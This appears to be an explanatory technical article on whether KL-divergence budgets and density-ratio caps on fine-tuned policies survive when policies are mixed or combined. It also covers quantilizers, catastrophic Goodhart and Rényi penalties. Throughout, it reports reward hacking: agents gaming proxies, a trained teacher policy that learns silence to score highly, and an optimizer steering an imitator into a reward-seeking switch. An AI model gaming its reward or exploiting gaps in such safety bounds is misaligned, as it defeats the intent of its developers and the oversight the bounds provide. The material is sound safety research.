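# Do KL divergence bounds survive when policies are combined?

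## Policies held close to a shared base

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy that gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the text so far. Developers usually start from a policy whose behaviour they trust, or at least know well, and train it to score higher on some measure of success while limiting how much it may differ from the original. They usually measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

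Such a limit applies to one policy at a time, but engineers also combine policies by picking between them at random, multiplying their probabilities, running them one after another, or averaging their networks. Whether a limit on each policy implies any limit on the combined policy is a mathematical question.

### Measuring distance from the base

Call the trusted starting point the base policy and write it π0. For a new policy π over the same outcomes x, the KL divergence is

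KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π0(x) ).

KL divergence is the average, over outcomes weighted by the new policy's probabilities, of the log of the new probability divided by the old one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose an automated assistant answers customer complaints. The base policy apologises with probability 0.6, offers a partial refund with probability 0.3 and a full refund with probability 0.1. A retrained policy has probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The KL divergence of the retrained policy from the base policy is the sum of 0.3·log(0.5) = −0.208, 0.4·log(1.33) = 0.115 and 0.3·log(3) = 0.330, which is 0.237 nats. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. It is infinite if the retrained policy ever produces an outcome that the base policy never does. It also depends on the order of the policies,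 and swapping them here gives 0.220 nats.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, defend this order, with the new policy first, as the cautious one, because the divergence grows large when the new policy favours actions that the base policy almost never takes. For example, a policy might put half its probability on one outcome and otherwise follow the base. If the base gave that outcome a probability of 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 nats. If the base gave it one in a million, the divergence is 6.2 nats, although the policy moves a similar amount of probability in both cases (0.4 and about 0.5).

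A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one episode, or of tokens in one text. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on what came before, and the log turns that product into a sum. So the KL divergence over a whole trajectory equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step, as Cohen and colleagues note. If an environment responds between actions, its probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio of trajectory probabilities. It matters whether a KL figure is per token or per text, because 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens is 5 nats per text.

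### Why designers limit the divergence

The reward is almost always a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which a high proxy reward goes along with real quality early in training. Stronger optimization then moves the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where the score tracks surface features such as length or an authoritative tone. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target.

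Older examples from games and simulators are more obvious. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites a boat-racing agent that raised its score by circling one boost forever, and simulated walkers that maximized speed by growing large legs and falling over. In language models, the symptoms of over-optimization include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and readable mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

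Staying near the base helps because the proxy is most reliable on the sort of output the base already produces. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, on an ordinary learned reward, a policy trained with a KL penalty did much better than one trained without it. The paper also argues that the penalty becomes unnecessary once the reward model is made pessimistic about unfamiliar outputs. Some developers of reasoning models also omit the penalty because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Limiting divergence from the base is a common safeguard, but its value depends on how badly the proxy fails away from the base.

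### The best policy under a penalty

The standard training objective subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the expected reward. For a reward r and a positive coefficient β, choose π to maximize

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π0).

The solution has a closed form, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it using only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Define a candidate

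π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives r(x) = β·log(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β·log Z. Substitute this for r in the objective, and the terms in π0 cancel, leaving

β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. If several policies are trained against the same base π0 with rewards r1, r2, ..., each ideal policy πi is proportional to π0·exp(ri/β). Real training only approximates this form.

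Dymetman traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and says that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) sets out the control version, in which the base is how a physical system behaves when left alone, and a KL divergence penalty applies to the controller's interventions.

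The coefficient β sets how much reward offsets one unit of divergence. For the complaints assistant, if the proxy is a customer rating of 0 for an apology, 1 for a partial refund and 2 for a full one, the optimum changes with β as follows.

| β | Apology | Partial refund | Full refund | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
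| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.06 |
| near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

A small β gives a company that refunds everybody, which customers rate highly and the company did not want.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy model in which the proxy looks accurate until optimization begins. The true reward is 0 for the one good output and −1 for any bad output, but the proxy mistakenly gives bad outputs a reward of 1. If the base produces bad outputs 1% of the time, the proxy's mean squared error on samples from the base is only 0.04. Yet the optimal policy for the KL-penalized proxy produces bad outputs 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. (The paper's β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) If the divergence from the base were instead capped at 0.1 nats, no policy could produce bad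 outputs more than about 8% of the time.

### A fixed penalty and a fixed budget

That last step used a KL budget, an upper limit B on KL(π‖π0). A fixed β is different because the resulting divergence depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward in the complaints example while keeping β at 1 gives the optimum in the row for β = 0.5, which raises the divergence from 0.30 to 1.06 nats.

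For a single problem, the two approaches can pick the same policy. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves that for every tolerance tight enough to bind, some penalty coefficient has the same optimum. But the matching coefficient generally changes with the prompt, the reward and the base policy. Two parts trained with the same coefficient β may therefore be at very different distances from π0, so a claim about budgets does not follow from their shared penalty.

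Practitioners often adjust β to reach a chosen divergence. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple rule that halves β after an update if the measured divergence is below the target by more than a factor of 1.5, and doubles it if the divergence is above the target by more than that factor. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the best version of this rule scored 0.74 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.72 for the best fixed penalty and 0.82 for clipping the probability ratios directly. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tuned β in safety training so that the resulting divergence preserved the model's helpfulness reward. Neither procedure guarantees that a policy stays within a divergence budget, because the divergence can overshoot before β adjusts, so the budget still needs to be verified on the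 finished policy.

### Density-ratio caps and quantilizers

A KL budget limits an average. A stricter kind of limit applies to every outcome separately. A policy has density-ratio cap c if it gives no outcome more than c times its base probability:

π(x) ≤ c · π0(x) for every x.

Information theorists call the logarithm of the smallest such c the max-divergence, or the Rényi divergence of infinite order. The retrained assistant with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 has a cap of 3 because it tripled the chance of a full refund.

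If a policy has a cap of c, meaning it never multiplies an outcome's base probability by more than c, its KL divergence from the base is at most log c. This is because the divergence is an average of log probability ratios, none of which exceeds log c. However, a KL budget of log c does not imply a cap of c. For example, a policy that gives 1% of its probability to a one-in-a-million outcome, and otherwise follows the base, has a divergence of only 0.08 nats but multiplies that outcome's probability by 10,000. If no two rewards differ by more than R, the KL-regularized optimum for a fixed β does have a cap, exp(R/β).

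Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantilizer in 2015. It is an agent with a cap built into its design, meant as a milder alternative to one that maximizes expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* gives the example of a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks outcomes by estimated utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the base. With q = 0.1 and a base that imitates people, it acts like a person on their best day in ten, as ranked by estimated utility.

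Inside the top fraction, every outcome's probability rises by the same factor, 1/q. Everything else drops to zero and adds nothing to the divergence. The log ratio is therefore log(1/q) wherever the quantilizer puts any probability, and its average is the same number:

KL(quantilizer‖π0) = log(1/q).

At q = 0.1 this is 2.3 nats and at q = 0.01 it is 4.6 nats.

The equality holds only when the cut falls between outcomes. When the cut falls inside an outcome, Carey's quantilizer gives that outcome only the leftover probability. With q = 0.2 in the complaints example, ranked by customer rating, the full refund's probability rises from 0.1 under the base to 0.5, and the partial refund gets the remaining 0.5 instead of the 1.5 that full scaling would give it. The divergence is 1.06 nats, below log 5 = 1.61. The cap of 1/q holds in both cases, which preserves Taylor's guarantee that the expected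 cost of using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of using the base.

Quantilizers and KL-regularized policies are closely related. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards that are 1 on a chosen set of outcomes and 0 elsewhere. As β shrinks toward zero, the KL-regularized optimum approaches the base policy restricted to that set and rescaled. This limit has the smallest divergence from the base of any policy that stays entirely inside the set. If the set is the top fraction q, the limit is the quantilizer.

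### Ways of combining parts

Suppose we have several policies π1, …, πn, called the parts, each within a budget measured against the same π0. There are six common ways to build one system from them.

- A mixture takes a weighted average of the parts' probabilities, Σ wi·πi(x) with weights that sum to one, as when a clinic assigns each patient to one of two doctors by coin toss.
- A product raises the parts' probabilities to chosen powers, multiplies them and rescales the result to sum to one, much as two friends might choose a restaurant by multiplying their scores, so that a near-zero from either one all but rules a place out.
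- A sequence has one part act first and another continue from wherever the first left off, like a cook who takes over a half-made stew.
- Parallel running has each part produce its own output at the same time, with the whole set of outputs as the outcome, like two decorators painting different rooms of one house.
- Re-basing measures each new policy against the previous policy instead of π0, like a photocopy of a photocopy that somebody checks only against the last copy.
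- Weight averaging takes the mean of the numerical parameters inside the parts' neural networks, which is like averaging two cake recipes ingredient by ingredient and baking the result.

When the powers in a product sum to one, the product is a rescaled geometric mean of its parts. Dvijotham and Todorov use a rescaled product of two functions as basic notation for control and show that solutions to some problems with different final costs combine analytically into optimal solutions to new ones. Current training methods routinely change the base from which they measure divergence. For example, Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, measures divergence from the recent checkpoint that generated the training data, so the method needs no separate reference model.

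Suppose that every part πi satisfies KL(πi‖π0) ≤ B for a fixed budget B, and let π be the combined policy. There are three possibilities. The combined policy may satisfy the same bound, KL(π‖π0) ≤ B, for every base and every choice of parts. It may instead satisfy KL(π‖π0) ≤ C·B, where the constant C can depend only on the number of parts and their weights. Or its divergence may exceed any limit while every part stays within B. The same three possibilities arise for density-ratio caps. Any answer must specify whether the bound covers a single action or a whole trajectory, because the two cases may differ. If the same bound always holds, a developer can check each part alone and then combine them without further checks. If no constant exists, the developer must also measure the combined policy or know more about how the parts relate to one another.

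## What each kind of bound guarantees about rare harms

Designers hold a policy near its base mainly so that harms that are rare under the base stay rare. A density-ratio cap gives a strong guarantee of this, while a KL budget of the same size gives a much weaker one. Both guarantees are relative to the base policy, so neither helps much if the base is unsafe.

### The quantilizer's cost guarantee

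Suppose every outcome x has a hidden cost h(x), zero or more, that the utility function leaves out. MIRI gives the example of a system whose task is to cure cancer, and which might lower the cancer rate by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. Taylor's guarantee, that a q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's, holds whatever the cost function is, and the proof takes one line. Because a quantilizer π has a cap of 1/q,

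Σ π(x)·h(x) ≤ Σ (π0(x)/q)·h(x) = (1/q) · Σ π0(x)·h(x).

The inequality needs non-negative costs, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse it. The cap is the only property of quantilizers it uses, so every policy with a cap of 1/q has the same guarantee. One example is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the base and keeps the one with the highest score. The result can be harmful only if at least one of the n draws was harmful, so the chance of harm is at most n times the base's.

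If the cost is 1 when a harmful event occurs and 0 otherwise, the guarantee bounds the event's probability. An event with probability p under the base has probability at most p/q under the quantilizer.

A smaller q raises average utility but also raises the worst-case hidden cost. Suppose estimated utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base, and the base's expected hidden cost is 0.005. The top fraction q has an average utility of 1 − q/2. In the worst case, all the hidden cost lies in that fraction, which leaves a guaranteed net utility of 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q. This is 0.495 at q = 1, where the policy just imitates the base. It rises to 0.90 at q = 0.1, falls back to 0.495 at q = 0.01, and is about −4 at q = 0.001.

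### Why the quantilizer is optimal, and under what assumptions

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility among all policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's for every non-negative cost function.

For a cost function that is 1 on a single outcome x and 0 everywhere else, the requirement becomes π(x) ≤ π0(x)/q. Since this must hold for every x, the requirement is equivalent to a cap of 1/q on the ratio π(x)/π0(x). The quantilizer maximizes expected utility under this cap by giving the best outcome as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add to one.

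The theorem assumes that the hidden term can only reduce utility, that the designers know the average reduction under the base but nothing else about where it falls, and that this average is small. If they could also bound the largest possible reduction, a plain maximizer would also be guaranteed at least its utility minus that bound.

The first assumption seems to me the shakiest... 

since ordinary actions can have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms. Under the base the two may roughly cancel. A quantilizer could multiply the harms by 1/q and lose the benefits, and MIRI lists this among the cases where quantilizers do badly. Repeated decisions are another, which the section on sequences takes up.

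### What a KL budget guarantees

The closed form for the best KL-penalized policy also yields a bound for KL budgets. For any reward r and any β, the penalized objective is never more than β·log Z, where Z is the base policy's average of exp(r/β). Rearranging gives

E_π[r] ≤ β·KL(π‖π0) + β·log Z.

Let r be 1 on a harmful event and 0 elsewhere, so that the left side is the event's probability under π. If its base probability is p, choose β = 1/ln(1/p). Then exp(r/β) is 1/p on the event and 1 elsewhere, and its average under the base is p·(1/p) + (1 − p), which is less than 2. A policy with a KL budget of ε therefore satisfies

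π(event) ≤ (ε + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6 nats, so the fair comparison is with a KL budget of 4.6 nats.

| Probability under the base | Limit under the KL budget | Limit under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.77 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.38 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.26 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.19 | 0.0000000001 |

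For a one-in-a-million event, the KL budget allows a probability of up to about 0.38, while the quantilizer allows at most 0.0001. If the event were a million times rarer, the probability allowed by the KL budget would only halve.

The 0.38 bound is tight. A policy that gives the event a probability of 0.381, and otherwise follows the base, has a divergence of 4.6 nats. It multiplies the event's probability by 381,000, but the log of 381,000 is only 12.85. Weighting that by 0.381 gives 4.90 nats, and the remaining outcomes, each less likely than before, lower the total by 0.30. Because KL divergence averages the log ratio, a bound on it can allow a huge ratio for one outcome, while a cap of 100 limits the ratio for every outcome.

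A KL budget of about 0.00036 nats would guarantee the same limit as the quantilizer here, because raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 0.0001 requires at least that much divergence. (This figure uses the exact two-outcome divergence, because the ln 2 in the simple formula is far larger than such small budgets.) But that budget is nearly 13,000 times smaller than 4.6 nats and would leave almost no room for useful optimization.

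### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

The bound above involves the base policy's average of exp(r/β), which can be infinite. This happens for every β when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward above x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL budget then places no limit on the average reward. If the reward has a finite mean under the base policy, then for any target M and any budget ε above zero, some policy has a mean reward above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε.

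The construction uses a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to m/t. Each outcome above the threshold has a value greater than t, so together they add at least about m to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly m/t times the log of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, that log grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

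If a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the base policy, for x of at least 1, its mean is 1.5. With m = 1,000 and a threshold t of 100 million, the new policy exceeds the threshold once in 100,000 outputs. Its mean reward is about 1,500, but its divergence from the base policy is only about 0.0004 nats. If the tail were exponential instead, the divergence would be about m nats, however high the threshold was.

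Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart when the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy and true utility has a light tail. The proxy reward then goes to infinity while true utility barely moves from the base policy's level, because with a light tail a vanishing divergence implies a vanishing change in the mean.

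The light-tailed counterpart is more encouraging. If the error and the true utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes true utility grow without limit. Independence matters a great deal here. In one of their examples true utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy has errors only on mediocre outputs, those with utility between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of utility. Even so, selecting ever higher proxy scores mostly selects mediocre outputs with large errors. (The paper gives the limiting average utility as 0. A normal tail favours the top of the mediocre range, so the limit should be 1, which is still a ceiling.)

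A cap does prevent the mean proxy reward from growing without limit. On the reward with tail 1/x³, no policy with a cap of 100 can have a mean above about 7, and the quantilizer at q = 0.01 attains it. But a cap does not ensure that optimizing the proxy raises true utility. Kwa and colleagues studied a policy that samples from the base restricted to outputs above a proxy threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then average true utility falls back to the base's as the threshold rises. In that case, a quantilizer with a tiny q would take on a larger risk of harm for almost no gain in true utility.

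Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for such tails, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random text and the Starling scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed, and hence light-tailed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

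Since random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in mean reward, whereas the theorem describes policies that gain a lot of reward with little divergence.

This is decent evidence about two models, both now old. A light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them, and nobody can search all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Over-optimization also happens with light-tailed rewards, which the paper attributes to errors that depend on true quality. The paper also notes that the theorem's low-divergence policies are one of several families of high-scoring policies, so training may not find them. Its greater concern is training that holds the divergence at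 a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, with little extra divergence. In that case, the paper suggests, true utility would probably end up near the base model's level.

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but clipping a reward to bound it gives all outcomes beyond the limit the same score. The authors give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

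### Penalties stronger than KL

Between a KL budget and a cap lies a whole family of measures. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(π‖π0) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ π(x)^α · π0(x)^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence of order α never decreases as α grows. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the log of the smallest cap on π(x)/π0(x) as α goes to infinity. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (π(x)/π0(x) − 1)² under the base policy π0.

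Grouping outcomes into "the event" and "everything else" cannot raise any of these divergences. Keeping only the event's term in the sum then shows that, under a budget of ε at order α, an event with base probability p has probability at most (p·e^ε)^((α−1)/α). For a one-in-a-million event and a budget of 4.6 nats, the limit is 0.38 for KL, 0.01 at order 2, 0.001 at order 4, 0.00025 at order 10 and 0.0001 for the cap. Moving from KL to order 2 gives most of the improvement.

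In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that bounding the Rényi divergence at any order above 1 prevents catastrophic Goodhart when the reward's tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. This covers many heavy tails, but not power laws such as 1/x³. For a reward with a 1/x³ tail, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality still shows that an order-2 budget of 4.6 nats keeps the mean reward below about 17.

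They also derived the best policy under each budget. It multiplies the base probability by (r(x) − t)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards above a threshold t, assigns zero probability below it, and then normalizes. At order 2, the multiplier rises linearly with the reward above the threshold, whereas under KL it rises exponentially. As α goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero, the multiplier becomes constant above the threshold, and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

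Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small proxy reward model and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. To make the proxy's scores heavy-tailed, they raised them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. The same contrast appeared when they trained a policy to find nonsense token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores highly.

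The heavy tails in the first experiment were artificial, and according to the paper, common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The paper also uses the same penalty coefficient for every order. Because the higher orders are never smaller than KL, some of the benefit may come from a stricter penalty overall. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves performance guarantees for KL-regularized learning under light-tailed noise but leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

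*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a different argument for chi-squared. Chi-squared bounds a reward model's average error under a new policy, and no comparable bound holds for KL. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average error is at most √(M(1 + χ²)), where M is the reward model's mean squared error under the base policy. If M is 0.04 and χ² is 3, the average error is at most 0.4.

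One recommendation is to add the chi-squared and KL penalties. When rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy can then make any response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference policy does, up to a constant factor, instead of the exp(R/β) times that KL alone allows. When R/β = 10, these limits are roughly 11 and 22,000.

Stricter penalties do not always produce better models. *SpatialThinker* (2025) compared penalties on a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about the layout of scenes. With both coefficients set to 0.01, training with a chi-squared penalty gave worse results on several subtasks than training with a KL penalty or no penalty, especially on judging depth and distance. The comparison measured accuracy on ordinary questions, so it is evidence about how a stricter penalty affects accuracy but not about whether it prevents rare harms.

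### When the base policy is only an imitation

Every guarantee so far limits the chance of harm to a multiple of the base policy's own chance, or to that chance plus some amount. But the policy people trust is usually a human one, and the base policy is a model that predicts it. Cohen and colleagues argue that the difference between the two can undo the guarantee.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted person never takes some action, but the base model gives that action a probability of 1% because it cannot rule it out. The person's divergence from the base model can be as low as about 0.01 nats. A new policy identical to the base model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

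The main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, which predicts the demonstrator's behavior using a weighted average of many hypotheses about it. The idealized version includes every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

1. Pick a simple event that has never happened before. For each hypothesis about the demonstrator there is a twin that behaves identically until the event, and afterwards pursues near-maximal reward.
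2. The twin's program is longer by only some number of bits Δ, enough to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy. Its weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Before the event the two predict the same things, so no amount of data can separate them.
4. When the event comes, the imitator still gives the switch a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. An optimizer can make the switch for a one-off cost of about Δ bits of divergence, however long it acts afterwards.

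If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a million, even if the demonstrator would never make it. A KL limit of 13.9 nats would let the policy make the switch with certainty. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would keep the probability of the switch to about 0.0001 if the imitator's probability were no higher than one in a million. The cap therefore still helps, but the demonstrator's risk is zero, so no finite multiple of it bounds the quantilizer's risk.

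More training data helps very little. Its only effect in the theorem is to make unprecedented events more complex, and the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral-8x7B as both the base policy and the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies sounded. The policy's architecture limited the total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token episode.

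The trained teachers learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and staying silent fit many replies into one episode. The policy used much of its KL budget early, to establish the silence. After that, the base model predicted further silence, so staying silent added little KL divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

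GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the 20-nat teacher better than the base model in 11.3% of pairs, and the 10-nat teacher better than the base model in 15.3%. It judged the 20-nat teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in only 17.7%. Longer episodes with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but they did not make the silence less frequent, and with 20 nats they made it more frequent. The paper concludes that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the per-token figure.

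They also point out that e^10 is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model learned to predict.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an optimizer can steer an imitative model into simple behaviour that its human sources would rarely show. It does not show that reward-maximizing strategies are simple in general, and the behaviour it found, a teacher being rude, is far less harmful than a catastrophe. The theorem concerns an idealized predictor that nobody can build.

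Their remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the base. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If these probabilities add up to less than one, the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so an upper bound on the first also bounds the second. The same holds for caps, because a policy that stays below c times the imitator's probabilities also stays below c times the demonstrator's.

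The true demonstrator stays in the set with high probability if it was among the original hypotheses and the set is wide enough. A wider set leads to more disagreement and more requests for help, though the chance of asking shrinks over time. The exact method is intractable. The paper suggests that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but expresses reluctance to rely on one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

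## Mixtures keep the budget when one part is chosen for the whole episode

A mixture is the easiest combination to bound. If a system picks one part at random when an episode begins and follows it to the end, the system satisfies any KL budget or density-ratio cap that all the parts satisfy. If it picks again at every step, neither limit is guaranteed to hold.

### The mixture identity

Let m be the mixture of π1, …, πn with weights w1, …, wn, so that m(x) = Σ wi·πi(x). Its divergence from the base is

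KL(m‖π0) = Σ wi·KL(πi‖π0) − Σ wi·KL(πi‖m).

To prove this, split each log ratio in two:

log(πi(x)/π0(x)) = log(πi(x)/m(x)) + log(m(x)/π0(x)).

We average both sides under πi, multiply by wi and sum over the parts. The left side becomes the weighted average of the parts' divergences from the base, and the log(πi/m) term becomes the weighted average of their divergences from the mixture. Because log(m/π0) is the same for every part, it factors out of the sum. The weighted probabilities multiplying it add up to m, so this term is KL(m‖π0).

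KL divergence is never negative, so the mixture's divergence is at most the weighted average of the parts' divergences. If every part is within a budget B, so is the mixture. *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) calls this the compensation identity, and *Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021) adds that the mixture's divergence equals the average only when all the parts are identical.

The retrained complaints assistant offers an apology, a partial refund and a full refund with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A stingier assistant offers them with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Their divergences from the base are 0.237 and 0.092 nats, which average 0.164. An even mixture of the two has probabilities 0.55, 0.275 and 0.175, and its divergence is only 0.026 nats because the two assistants depart from the base in opposite directions.

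Mixing can save only a limited amount. Since m(x) is at least wi·πi(x), no outcome is more than 1/wi times as likely under part i as under the mixture. The part's divergence from the mixture is therefore at most log(1/wi). *Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) also uses this step. The total saving is at most Σ wi·log(1/wi), the entropy of the weights, which is never more than log n for n parts. The saving equals this entropy when the parts share no outcomes, as *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) shows.

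Two quantilizers with q = 0.01 and different utility functions might have top sets that don't overlap. Each has a divergence of ln 100 = 4.6 nats from the base policy. Their even mixture covers 2% of the base's probability and multiplies all of it by 50, so its divergence is ln 50 = 3.9 nats. If half of each top set were shared, the mixture's divergence would be 4.3 nats, and if the sets were identical, it would be 4.6 nats. An even mixture of a hundred such quantilizers whose top sets together cover every outcome exactly once would be the base policy, with zero divergence and no optimization left.

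Caps average too. If part i has a cap of ci, then

m(x) = Σ wi·πi(x) ≤ (Σ wi·ci)·π0(x).

Mixing the base (cap 1) evenly with a quantilizer (cap 100) gives a policy with a cap of 50.5. Budgets on Rényi divergences of orders between 1 (KL) and infinity (the cap) also hold after mixing, because the sum inside the divergence's logarithm is convex in π.

The probability of any harmful event under the mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities under the parts. That is good enough when every part has a bound, but one unsafe part makes an ordinary mixture unsafe, as Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) point out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*.

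### Drawing again at every step

The proof works for any kind of outcome, so x can be a whole trajectory. If a system draws part i with probability wi at the start and follows it throughout, the probability of each trajectory is the weighted average of its probabilities under the parts. So if every part meets the trajectory budget, the mixture does too, and the same is true of a cap on trajectories.

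Averaging the parts' action probabilities at each step is equivalent to drawing a new part at every step, and it can produce a very different policy from drawing one part for the whole episode.

Suppose the base policy goes left or right with equal probability and then takes one action. On each side, the base takes a disastrous action once in a trillion times.

- Part A goes left 99% of the time and then acts like the base. In the 1% of episodes where it goes right, it always takes the disastrous action.
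- Part B is the mirror image. It goes right 99% of the time and acts like the base there, but on the left it always takes the disastrous action.

Part A's choice of side adds 0.64 nats to its trajectory divergence. Its behaviour on the right has a divergence of ln(10^12) = 27.6 nats, but it goes right only 1% of the time, so this adds 0.28 nats. Its trajectory divergence is therefore about 0.91 nats, and part B's is the same.

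Averaging the two policies at every step makes the first move an even choice between left and right, as in the base. But on either side, one of the two policies always takes the disastrous action, so the averaged policy takes it half the time. The divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5·10^12) + 0.5·ln(0.5), or 13.1 nats.

| Policy | Chance of disaster | Trajectory KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 in a trillion | 0 |
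| Part A or part B alone | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| One part drawn for the whole episode | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| A new part drawn at every step | 0.50 | 13.1 |

Each part is dangerous only in a state it rarely reaches, and the other part nearly always reaches that state. A trajectory budget weights a part's behaviour in each state by how often the part reaches it, so the budget barely constrains behaviour in states the part almost never reaches.

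The step-by-step mixture's divergence can exceed any constant multiple of the budget. Let ε be the disastrous action's base probability and δ the chance that a part goes to its bad side. Each part's divergence is at most ln 2 + δ·ln(1/ε), while the mixture's is about ½·ln(1/ε) − ln 2. If δ is 0.3/ln(1/ε), then as ε approaches 0, each part's divergence stays below 1 nat while the mixture's grows without limit.

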